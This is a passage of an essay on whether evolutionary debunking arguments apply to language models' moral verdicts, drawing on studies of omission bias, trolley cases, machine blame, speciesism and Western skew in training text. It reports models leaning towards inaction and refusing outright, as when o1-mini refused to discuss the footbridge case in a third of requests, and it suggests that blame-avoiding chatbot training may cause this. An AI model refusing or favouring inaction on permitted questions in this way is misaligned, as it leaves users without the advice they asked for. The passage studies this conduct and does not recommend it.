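If Vavova is right, a debunker should attack as little as possible. Kahane doubts that a debunker can keep the attack that narrow. Greene asks how people who live comfortably can go on ignoring distant children if only an accident of evolution makes them insensitive to those children. Kahane replies that an egoist could ask why he should sacrifice his own welfare for others merely because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to their suffering. The egoist's view is no safer from this kind of argument, since selection obviously favoured animals that looked after themselves. The belief that pain is bad is also among the clearest candidates for an evolutionary explanation, and without some such belief utilitarians cannot say what to maximise.

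The argument may even apply beyond morality. Dale and Saad cite Kahane and the philosopher Selim Berker among those who treat this as a reason to reject debunking arguments. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common form of the objection. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and that is "crazy talk". In Vavova's example, we take the fact that past tigers ate meat as a reason to think the next one will, and evolution plainly favoured ancestors who reasoned this way. If that origin discredits our beliefs about what counts as a reason, we can no longer trust the reasons the debunker gives us.

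Street accepts that her dilemma extends to reasons for belief, and would give up realism about them too. Others reject the debunker's conclusion because they are surer that burning cats for fun is wrong than of any premise in the debunker's argument. Kahane allows this reply but warns that the feeling of certainty might have a debunking explanation too. Even if the reply is sound, it supports only our own beliefs, not a model's verdicts.

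A third response is to distrust each moral belief in proportion to evolution's influence on it. Kahane says this might be possible because moral opinions differ too much between cultures for evolution to straightforwardly explain them all, but he expects that we would still have to give up many of our most fundamental beliefs. The approach is more promising for models, because researchers can sometimes compare the histories of two verdicts that came from the same corpus. Nearly everything a model learns in pretraining, including its objection to torture, comes from the text, so that origin can't be a reason to distrust one verdict more than another. The debunker has to name a narrower influence and give some reason to think it would produce the same verdict in cases where the verdict is false.

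### If moral truth depends on attitudes

So far we have assumed that moral truth is independent of what anyone values. Street rejects this. Her example of an alternative is a constructivist view, on which you have a reason to do something if the judgement that you have that reason would survive when you tested all your value judgements against one another. You can still be mistaken on this view. If you think you have a reason to treat outsiders worse, but that judgement would not survive the testing, it is false.

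On this view, the truth about what we have reason to do depends on values that evolution helped to supply, so evolution did not lead us away from that truth. It is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that we think they are. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Showing that we might have had other customs would not debunk our beliefs about table manners, since the manners would then have been different too. This is why Kahane concludes that debunking arguments presuppose realism. An odd result is that someone who changes their mind about the nature of morality could also have to change their mind about trolley cases.

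Kahane's conclusion is too strong for a model, because the attitudes that shaped its verdict may not be the ones that make it true. Suppose you ask whether you should report your friend, and the answer depends on your own values after reflection. If evolution made you loyal, and the model learned loyalty from other people whom evolution made loyal, that influence may lead the model to the right answer for you. But any evasiveness the model learned from its training data is not part of your values, so this added influence is off track whether or not moral truth is independent of us.

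The answer could instead depend on someone else's attitudes. If a society's attitudes determine what is right within it, as they determine etiquette, a model can go wrong by applying one society's attitudes to a question from another. If the attitudes of the raters or the developer determined what is right, preference training would track moral truth by definition, but then a company could make fraud permissible by rewriting its guidelines. A model may also have values of its own, and on Street's example of constructivism these would bear on what the model has reason to do, but they would not determine what you should do about your friend.

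Many people would rather consult the attitudes of humanity as a whole. Dale and Saad point out that humanity includes sadists and sociopaths, and that because preferences vary, someone has to choose how to combine them. Still, this view would make the rates in the numerical example easier to estimate. Researchers could ask people to think through a set of cases, then compare their settled judgements with the model's verdicts. They would have to decide how long people should think, what they should know beforehand and how to treat the sadists' judgements, and it is hard to see how they could decide all of that without making a moral judgement.

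## Testing whether human distortions pass through imitation

Models share many moral intuitions with people, including some that philosophers have tried to debunk. It may seem that whatever debunks the human intuition also debunks the model's verdict. This inheritance argument has four steps:

1. An off-track influence explains why people have the intuition.
2. The model gives the same verdict because it learned to write as those people do.
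3. Copying a verdict adds no support to it.
4. The model's verdict is therefore no better supported than the intuition.

Probabilities make step 3 precise. Let *H* mean that people condemn an act and *M* that the model condemns it. If the model only repeats people, then

P(wrong | *H* and *M*) = P(wrong | *H*)

and its verdict tells us nothing once we know what people think. If the human reaction is also unrelated to whether the act is wrong, P(wrong | *H*) is just P(wrong), and neither verdict is evidence.

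A model has no relatives, disgust or reputation of its own, but it can learn moral judgments that these influenced in the people who wrote its training text. For example, someone who is afraid of being called a snitch may write that informers are contemptible, and a model trained on that text can learn to make the same judgment without having the fear.

Step 2 needs evidence, because text is a poor record of gut reactions. People write down only some of their reactions, and they often write to persuade. Someone revolted by the idea of eating a dead pet may never mention it, while a philosopher publishes thirty pages arguing that eating the pet harms no one. If the model learned from the thirty pages, its verdict may reflect information that people's quick reactions don't, and the equation fails. Still, writing doesn't filter out every distortion. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not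 necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are pervasive in language, and so harder to remove by balancing a dataset than social biases are.

### Omission bias

People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Psychologists have documented this omission bias for decades. It presumably affects what people write, so a language model trained on human writing could plausibly inherit it.

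*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models for a bias toward inaction, using pairs of stories in which doing nothing has opposite results. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you ask. In the second, the friend will do so unless you stop them. If you think the deer should die, you should speak up in the first version and keep quiet in the second. A model that keeps quiet in both seems to care more about not acting than about what happens to the deer. The eight models tested did this in 6% to 55% of the 218 pairs, which Lee and colleagues had selected for being morally contested.

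Keeping quiet both times is not obviously a mistake, because you may be more responsible for what you do than for what you let your friend do. But this defence works best when acting would break a moral rule, and models also lean towards inaction even when acting wouldn't break one.

That result comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people in three studies and looked for the cause in a fourth. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems. The dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, such as the need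 to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective action problems and had a stronger omission bias in the dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a rule.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how often people and models chose the altruistic option on questions such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. People chose it about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before. On these questions, people had no bias towards inaction for the models to copy or exaggerate.

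The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias remained, and most models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Huang later divided this leaning into effects of word, position and verdict. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. Switching between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The models still showed an omission bias in these everyday cases but, according to Dolan, the people did not.

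In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

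If Llama had simply copied its omission bias from human writing, we would expect to find the bias in the base model. We would expect it even more in Centaur, whose extra training consisted of imitating people's choices. So a bias that a model shares with people need not be inherited from them, since the same bias can arise independently in both if it is an easy mistake to make.

Chatbot training could plausibly produce a lean towards inaction by itself. If an assistant tells you to confront your boss and you lose your job, you may blame the assistant, but you are less likely to blame it for telling you to leave things alone. A company that trains its assistant to avoid blame could therefore make it favour inaction, even if people had no such bias. This is only a guess about Llama. If it is right, an evolutionary explanation of human omission bias would not debunk the model's verdict, because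 it would be wrong about what caused that verdict. The company's caution might debunk it instead, since it would favour leaving the deer alone whether or not that was right.

Lee and colleagues' results also fit badly with simple copying. In all three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Llama 3.1's rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Larger models are generally better at predicting human text, so if copying fully explained the bias, it would be odd for the bias to shrink. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it intervened in both versions of 23% of the pairs, which is the opposite bias.

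However, doing nothing always means answering "no" in Lee and colleagues' questions, so a model that merely favours the word "no" will appear to have an omission bias. They could separate the two biases by also asking, "Will you let your friend euthanize the deer?", where doing nothing means answering "yes".

### Why pretraining may still matter

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues investigate why a fine-tuned model differs from its base, whereas Itzhak and colleagues investigate why fine-tuned models differ from one another, so their results need not conflict, though they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between models and found that the models' cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the data. Their scores for belief bias, for example, suggested that a base model with almost no measurable bias can still determine which way fine-tuning will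 shift its bias. They call this hidden tendency a latent bias, and their assumption that it exists is based partly on earlier work that found lower bias scores in base models than in fine-tuned ones.

A latent bias can be supposed behind anything, but *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) shows how to look for one. It studied misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer, that make a model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise give. Base models almost never switched answers in response to these cues. Across successive training stages, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. The researchers then checked whether a base model's internal activity could distinguish the prompts on which the tuned model later switched from those on which it didn't. It partly could for suggested answers,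 but for five other cues it did hardly better than the content of the question alone. Some biases therefore leave a detectable trace in the base model, while others leave almost none. Researchers could run the same check for omission bias in Llama 3.1.

A base model's bias could also go undetected because the model answers badly. Suppose its answer depends on the question in only 20% of trials and is a random "yes" or "no" in the rest. A real bias of 0.5 would then show up as 0.1, which a small experiment could miss. Including some questions with obvious answers would show whether this was happening.

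Base models can show human-like bias, though. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that even models without fine-tuning favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options that pay more. Base models also have moral concepts, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found internal directions for its moral categories already present in all seven of its base models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1.

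Most likely, Llama needed chatbot training to show an omission bias, though pretraining may have made it more or less prone to develop one. Cheung and colleagues traced the bias in only one family of models, so other models may have acquired theirs differently.

### Personal and impersonal harm

Greene attributes our reluctance to push the man off the footbridge to an evolved alarm at close-range violence. Models presumably have no such alarm, but they make a similar distinction. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave people and two old GPT-3.5 models sixty scenarios from Greene's experiments. Both the people and the models were more willing to endorse a harmful act for the greater good when it was impersonal, like diverting the trolley, than when it was personal, like pushing the man.

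Garcia and colleagues measure the effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the answers. It was 0.69 for people, and 2.23 and 12.11 for the two models. The spread is much smaller for the models, because thirty runs of the same model vary only by chance, while thirty people disagree with one another. A smaller spread raises *d*, so the second model's difference need not be eighteen times as large as the human one. For example, a difference of 40 percentage points gives a *d* of 2 if the spread is 20 points, and 10 if it is 4.

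Newer models also distinguish between pulling the lever and pushing the man. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the study that Himmelreich later repeated, GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of 1,000 requests but never recommended pushing the man. The figures for o1-mini were 99.2% and 40.1%. Neither model was applying one simple principle to every case. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes followed moral rules and sometimes favoured the greater good, depending on the dilemma.

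A model might have learned to treat the footbridge differently from people who felt the alarm, from the many philosophy papers about the case, or from safety training that taught it not to recommend hurting anybody. The model o1-mini refused outright to discuss the footbridge in 33.1% of requests, compared with 0.1% for the trolley, which hints at safety training.

If safety training caused the model's verdict, Greene's argument doesn't apply to it, although some other debunking argument might. If the philosophy papers caused it, whether Greene's argument applies depends partly on how those papers support the distinction. Some philosophers defend it with arguments, for example that pushing the man uses him as a means. Others take the intuition as a starting point, and the alarm may have influenced the model's verdict through their papers.

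### Blaming machines

People often blame a machine more than a person for the same accident. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found the same pattern in GPT-4, and wrote a new crash story to make sure that it wasn't repeating answers from its training text. In the story, a supermarket chain's vehicle swerves to avoid another car, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Some readers learned that a person was driving and others that the vehicle was fully automated. On a ten-point scale of blame, 259 Chinese participants gave the human driver 5.24 on average and the machine 6.73. GPT-4, which answered in English, gave them 3.80 and 6.72. GPT-4's bias was larger because it blamed the human driver less than the participants did, while blaming the machine about as much.

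Chu and colleagues take the result as a sign that GPT-4 may not simply be replicating a human bias from its training data. But testing the model on a new story only rules out a memorised answer. A model that has learned a general suspicion of driverless cars from newspapers will apply that inherited suspicion even to crashes it has never read about.

Their evidence about mechanisms is more useful. The human bias may arise because people see a machine's harmful action as more intentional than a person's. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human driver's in three of four unlucky crashes, whereas Americans in an earlier study had rated it as more intentional. If people blame machines because they read too much intention into them, exposing that error would not debunk GPT-4's verdict.

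The shared verdict may not be a mistake. Chu and colleagues point out that we might reasonably hold advanced technology to a higher standard than a human driver. The question about blame also referred to the automated driving system "and its manufacturer", and a company that had years to prepare for such crashes may well deserve more blame than a driver with half a second to react. When the researchers asked about the driverless car alone, the models tended to rate it less responsible than a human driver.

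### Animals

A language model seems unlikely to develop a bias in favour of the human species by itself. For *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide". On average, the models they tested classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. The models classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches Western custom. Developers have little apparent reason to deliberately teach a model to object more to fur than to meat, so this pattern probably comes from human text.

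Another of their results is more ambiguous. Asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals, four models wrote neutral or approving text 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins. The models may have learned this from people who eat pigs and keep dogs. But developers also train models to refuse, and the training examples may have mentioned dogs more often than pigs.

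Some of the models' preferences differ from most people's. When asked which of two sinking boats to save, models nearly always chose one human being over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults showed. When a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive capacity were dying of the same disease, people favoured the human, but all seven models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee.

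A model that copied average opinion would have saved the human. These models may have learned from the philosophers who argue that species doesn't matter in itself. Jotautaitė and colleagues raise another possibility, that the models relied on cognitive capacity because the question drew attention to it. They suspect that both human text and later training contribute to the models' biases, but they did not test the causes. The base models that Brazilek and Dunn studied nearly always preferred the answer that favoured animal welfare, so we shouldn't assume that a chatbot's indifference to farm animals comes from pretraining.

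### A test for inheritance

A debunker who claims that a model inherited a bias from human text should be able to show that people have the bias, that the base model has it, and that the bias changes when the relevant training text changes.

The first test requires giving people and models the same cases. Omission bias passes this test in the formal dilemmas but apparently not in the Reddit ones. The yes–no bias fails it because people barely have that bias. People and models should also respond to the same features of a case. If people blame the driverless car more when they think it acted intentionally, a model that inherited their bias should too.

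For the second, the experimenter needs a base model that can answer easy questions of the same form. If such a model shows no bias, as with Llama 3.1, the bias may still be latent, but the debunker then has to find a trace of it inside the model. The studies of personal harm, driverless cars and animals compared finished models with people, so they don't show whether the base models were already biased.

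The third test is the most demanding. To find out whether a model learned its omission bias from text, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of the base model on stories in which people are blamed for standing by, and another copy on equally many stories about something else. Both copies would then go through the same chatbot training. If the first copy ended up with less omission bias, that would show that text can affect the bias. The evidence would be stronger if stories that blame people for acting also increased the bias.

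Even a bias that passes all three may not come from the gut reaction the debunker has in mind. Researchers should therefore vary ordinary people's reactions and philosophers' arguments separately. If a model's verdict on the footbridge changes when they alter the angry comments but not when they alter the philosophy papers, Greene's explanation may well apply to it. If only the papers make a difference, the debunker has to show what is wrong with their arguments, or that the philosophers who wrote them were relying on the same gut reaction.

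## Testing for skew toward English-language and Western text

If models learned from human text to object more to fur than to meat, it matters who wrote that text. People outside the West have other customs and wrote much less of the training data, so a debunker might argue that a model's verdicts are only the opinions of people who happen to have written a lot in English.

### How much of the text is English

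Many pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.3%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compare similar figures with each language's share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, Chinese has 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. Hindi is the third most spoken language, but *Chitrakshara* (2026) puts it at only 0.2% of Common Crawl.

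Pages vary in length, so these are not shares of tokens. Most commercial developers don't publish their own mixtures, but even a deliberately multilingual corpus can be mostly English. *MrBERT* (2026) describes one that covers more than thirty European languages, in which English makes up 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%. The crawl may also have a larger share of English than the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that about 20% of all web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese.

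A growing part of the English text comes from language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. New models may therefore learn some of their verdicts from older models.

### How an uneven corpus could shape a verdict

Suppose two moral traditions differ about reporting a friend's minor fraud. Writers in tradition A condemn the report in 30% of the passages that discuss such a case, and writers in tradition B condemn it in 80%. If the model's tendency to condemn simply followed the text, it would be

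*q* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

where *a* and *b* are the two rates and *w* is tradition A's share of the passages. With equal shares, *q* is 0.55, and the model leans slightly against reporting. If 90% of the passages come from tradition A, *q* is 0.35, and the model leans towards reporting, although nobody in either tradition has changed their mind. Real models don't average this neatly. Liu and colleagues found that models which answered directly exaggerated an imbalance in their fine-tuning data, so the effect of *w* could be larger than the formula implies.

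An uneven corpus also affects what a model learns about people who write little of it. In 2023 roughly a third of the world's people had no internet access, and a model has to learn about many of them from what outsiders write. The training text about a village in Pakistan may come mostly from foreign news reports, which cover violence more often than hospitality.

Researchers have found three effects that are all called Western bias. A model's verdict may change with the language of the prompt, its default verdict may resemble what Westerners say, or it may misdescribe what people elsewhere think. These effects need not occur together. For example, a model could agree with Americans about loyalty in every prompt language and still describe Moroccan opinion accurately.

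### Resemblance to Western opinion

The best-known early evidence comes from *Which Humans?*, in which Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 countries who had taken the World Values Survey. The survey asks about politics, religion and trust as well as morality. They sampled 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and correlated its answers with each country's averages. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less GPT resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and the countries furthest from it included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

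Atari and colleagues conclude that GPT's psychology resembles that of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. GPT's resemblance to a country rose with the country's wealth (a correlation of 0.85) and internet access (0.69), but these are too closely related to tell which one matters. GPT was closest to Westerners but not very close to any population, because it was an outlier from all of them on two of the main dimensions along which answers varied.

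*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer instruction-tuned models match moral opinion in surveys better than earlier models did, but that they still match it best in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

### Misdescribing other people's values

Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do when they describe themselves, whereas people elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles.

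Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked several GPT models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations in a second test, which used local languages and 4,666 new participants in nine countries.

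Part of the gap could come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians choose "describes me extremely well" more readily than Canadians do, regardless of the statement, a model whose estimates don't reflect this habit will seem to underrate their moral concern. But an earlier version of the study found that GPT overestimated care and underestimated purity, and a habit of choosing high ratings doesn't easily explain errors in opposite directions. The participants also answered online, so they may be better educated and more cosmopolitan than most people in their countries.

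A mistake about what Moroccans value is a factual error rather than a moral one, but it can lead to a wrong moral verdict. For example, someone in Morocco who asks whether to report a friend needs advice that accounts for how the friend's family would react.

### Changing the language of the prompt

The largest multilingual study uses the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put 460 of them into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models, all now old. For each language, they recorded how often the model saved humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. This gives six numbers between 0 and 1, written as a vector **p**. The Moral Machine's 40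 million human answers give a matching vector, and the misalignment is the distance between the two:

MIS = ‖**p**ₕᵤₘₐₙ − **p**ₘₒdₑₗ‖ = √Σ*ᵢ*(*p*ₕᵤₘₐₙ,*ᵢ* − *p*ₘₒdₑₗ,*ᵢ*)²

It ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

Most models' answers clearly differed between languages. Llama 3.1 70B, which matched human answers best overall, always saved humans over animals when tested in most languages, but not in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it hardly favoured the fit over the unfit. The groups don't seem to follow cultural regions, since English, Finnish and Chinese were in the same one.

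Models also did not fit human opinion better in widely spoken languages. Llama's misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. The number of speakers is a poor measure of the amount of training text, since Hindi has many speakers but not much text online. But Luxembourgish doesn't have much text online either, and Llama did better in both languages than in English, so on these dilemmas, at least, more text did not bring a closer fit.

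Some of the variation between languages may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased prompts for two Llama models without changing the language, at least four of the five versions got the same answer in only 75.9% of cases. A translation changes the wording too, so it will change some verdicts even if culture has no effect.

If a change of language made a model adopt the morality of the people who speak it, its answers in Hindi should fit Hindi speakers about as well as its answers in English fit English speakers. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged in their own language. They scored the models by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

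| Language | Fit with native speakers' judgments (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models may score low in Hindi because they understand or reason less well in it, rather than because they hold Western views when they answer in it. Farid and colleagues found that one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, gave shorter explanations in Hindi. Its explanations appealed mostly to duty in Hindi and to consequences in the other five languages, a pattern the researchers consider broadly consistent with work on South Asian morality. So the model may have learned some of the local style of argument without reaching the local verdicts.

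Other studies find that models' answers change with the language used but don't match the views of its speakers. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) reported this for an earlier generation of models. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a newer model with two large values surveys and found that its answers varied by language but did not preserve the real differences between countries. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), models rated purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese, although Western bias in models usually involves low ratings for purity.

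### Models built in China

If the developer's culture determined a model's values, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One was the questionnaire on six moral values, which 517 Chinese and 515 American people had answered. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. The researchers removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured how alike two patterns of ratings **u** and **v** were by their cosine similarity:

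cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

This is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

All twenty models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants. On the questions about justifiable acts, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese or telling the model that it was from China also narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap came largely from a few questions. The models and the Americans judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

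On the values questionnaire, the average of Chinese people's answers was slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This pattern was much stronger in the models, but its presence in the human data is a reason not to treat a country's average as the view of its people.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the cause because the developers keep their training data secret. One possible cause is the amount of English text in that data. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones. Training models to be harmless could have raised their ratings for care, which accounted for most of the gap on the values questionnaire. The people who rate responses may also have influenced the results. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different mixtures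 of languages and keep the later training the same.

### From unrepresentative to unreliable

If they did this and found that the amount of English text explains a verdict, that verdict would be unrepresentative of human opinion but could still be correct. Medical journals over-represent doctors, and we trust them more for that reason. Someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with homosexuality will not regard the models' tolerance of it as an error just because most of the Chinese participants disagreed. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, therefore compare models' answers not only with popular opinion but also with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. These documents have authors and histories too, but they at least provide a standard other than majority opinion.

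Models would have answered differently if another language had dominated the web, but this is also a weak reason to doubt their answers, for the reasons that apply to contingency in general. The debunker needs a further premise to undermine them.

One possibility is that the amount of text supporting a view has nothing to do with its merit. English is common online largely because Britain had an empire and the United States was rich and built much of the early internet. These causes don't depend on whether English speakers are right about loyalty. On this view, *w* in the formula above is an off-track influence, even if the writers in both traditions thought carefully about friendship.

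This premise threatens only verdicts on which the traditions differ. If writers in both traditions condemn an act equally often, then *a* = *b*, and the formula gives *q* = *a* for any *w*. Skew can't explain why a model condemns torturing children for fun, because more text from any other tradition would have led it to the same verdict. Where the traditions do differ, the premise undermines the model's reason for siding with one of them, but not the evidence that either tradition provides.

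A defender of the model can reply that some views are common in the training text because people found the arguments for them convincing. Opponents of slavery, for example, had to persuade many people who had grown up thinking it normal. If they succeeded partly because they were right, then their being right helps explain why there is so much text against slavery, much as the baby's sex explains the baby's name in White's example.

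The reply is plausible for views that compete within one language, where each side can read the other. It is much weaker as a defence of one language having a larger share of the text than another, because English writers who never read Hindi writers have not won an argument with them. Even within a language, people write little about what they take for granted, and AI-generated pages can repeat a common view many times without persuading anybody. The defender therefore has to show that a particular view spread by argument, and can't infer this from the number of pages that express it.

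The debunker could instead appeal to disagreement between equally reliable traditions. Suppose that two traditions each give the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no moral questions, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and that their errors are independent. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. A model that always repeats tradition A's answer will therefore be right only half the time on the questions where the traditions disagree, which are the questions where the skew affects its answer.

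Much depends on whether the two traditions are equally reliable. If tradition B is right only 60% of the time, tradition A will be right in 73% of their disagreements. We have to rely on some of our own moral beliefs to judge how reliable each one is, as Vavova says of debunking arguments generally. Few people would consider a tradition equally reliable about the status of women if it had never let women take part in the discussion. It is harder to find such a reason for preferring either side on the question of whether to report a friend.

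This argument gives people raised in tradition A as much reason for doubt as it gives the model's users. The corpus can also hide the disagreement, because a user who gets one confident answer may never learn that many thoughtful people would have given another.

A relativist can argue more directly that a skew toward Western text undermines a model's verdicts. If moral truth depends on a community's norms, applying American norms in Morocco gives false verdicts. Misdescribing a community's values then matters much more, because a model that is wrong about what Moroccans value will also be wrong about what is right in Morocco. A relativist might also want a model's verdicts to change from one community to another.

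But the language of a prompt doesn't reliably identify the user's community. A person who writes in Arabic could be a Christian in Beirut or a student in Detroit, and someone in Lagos may write in English. Even if the model had the user's location, the correct verdict would depend on whether the relevant community was the country, the religion or the family, and on whether the majority's view was correct for everyone in it. Relativism makes skew a serious fault, but it doesn't establish which verdict is correct.

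### A test in several languages

To find out which verdicts are vulnerable, experimenters can put the same case to a model in several languages. For the insurance example, they should have native speakers translate the story and other people translate it back, to catch changes in meaning. They should also vary the setting separately from the language, for example by running each translation once with the friend living in Leeds and once with the friend living in Lahore. If the verdict differs between the two cities, even in English, the model may be responding to a relevant difference, such as how the police treat suspects. If it differs only between languages, the model has given different verdicts on the same facts.

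Some controls matter more when a test compares languages. The bias towards "no" that Braun found in English may be absent in other languages, so a yes/no question could produce a difference between languages that is unrelated to morality. Experimenters should reverse the question in every language. They should also paraphrase it within each language to measure how much the verdict varies with wording alone, and include a few easy cases to check that the model is proficient enough in the language for its verdicts to be meaningful.

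Finally, they should ask native speakers to judge the same story, because a verdict that stays the same across languages may still be skewed. The model may be repeating something people everywhere accept, or it may be applying the English-language view in every language.

| The model's verdict | Native speakers' verdicts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every language | Agree across languages | The balance of languages in the corpus probably doesn't explain the verdict |
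| Same in every language | Differ | The model may be applying one tradition everywhere, and the debunker can ask why it favours that one |
| Changes | Agree across languages | Translation, weak understanding or response-form bias is the first suspect |
| Changes | Differ in the same way | The model is following local opinion, which a relativist may welcome |
| Changes | Differ in some other way | The model matches neither a shared morality nor the local ones |

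Unless moral truth varies between communities, a user whose model gives opposite verdicts on the same case in two languages has the same reason for doubt as if two copies of the model had disagreed.

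## Testing for the influence of raters and their instructions

Far fewer people rate a model's responses than wrote its pretraining text. If most of one company's raters think you shouldn't report a friend, its model may learn to say so regardless of how opinion is divided in that text. The raters also follow instructions, and sometimes another model does the rating from written principles. A debunker has to separate the influence of the raters themselves from that of the instructions or principles, because a rater's nationality seems to have nothing to do with whether reporting a friend is wrong, while there may be a good reason for an instruction.

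### From a rating to a verdict

InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and rank other responses. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses provided 36 comparisons.

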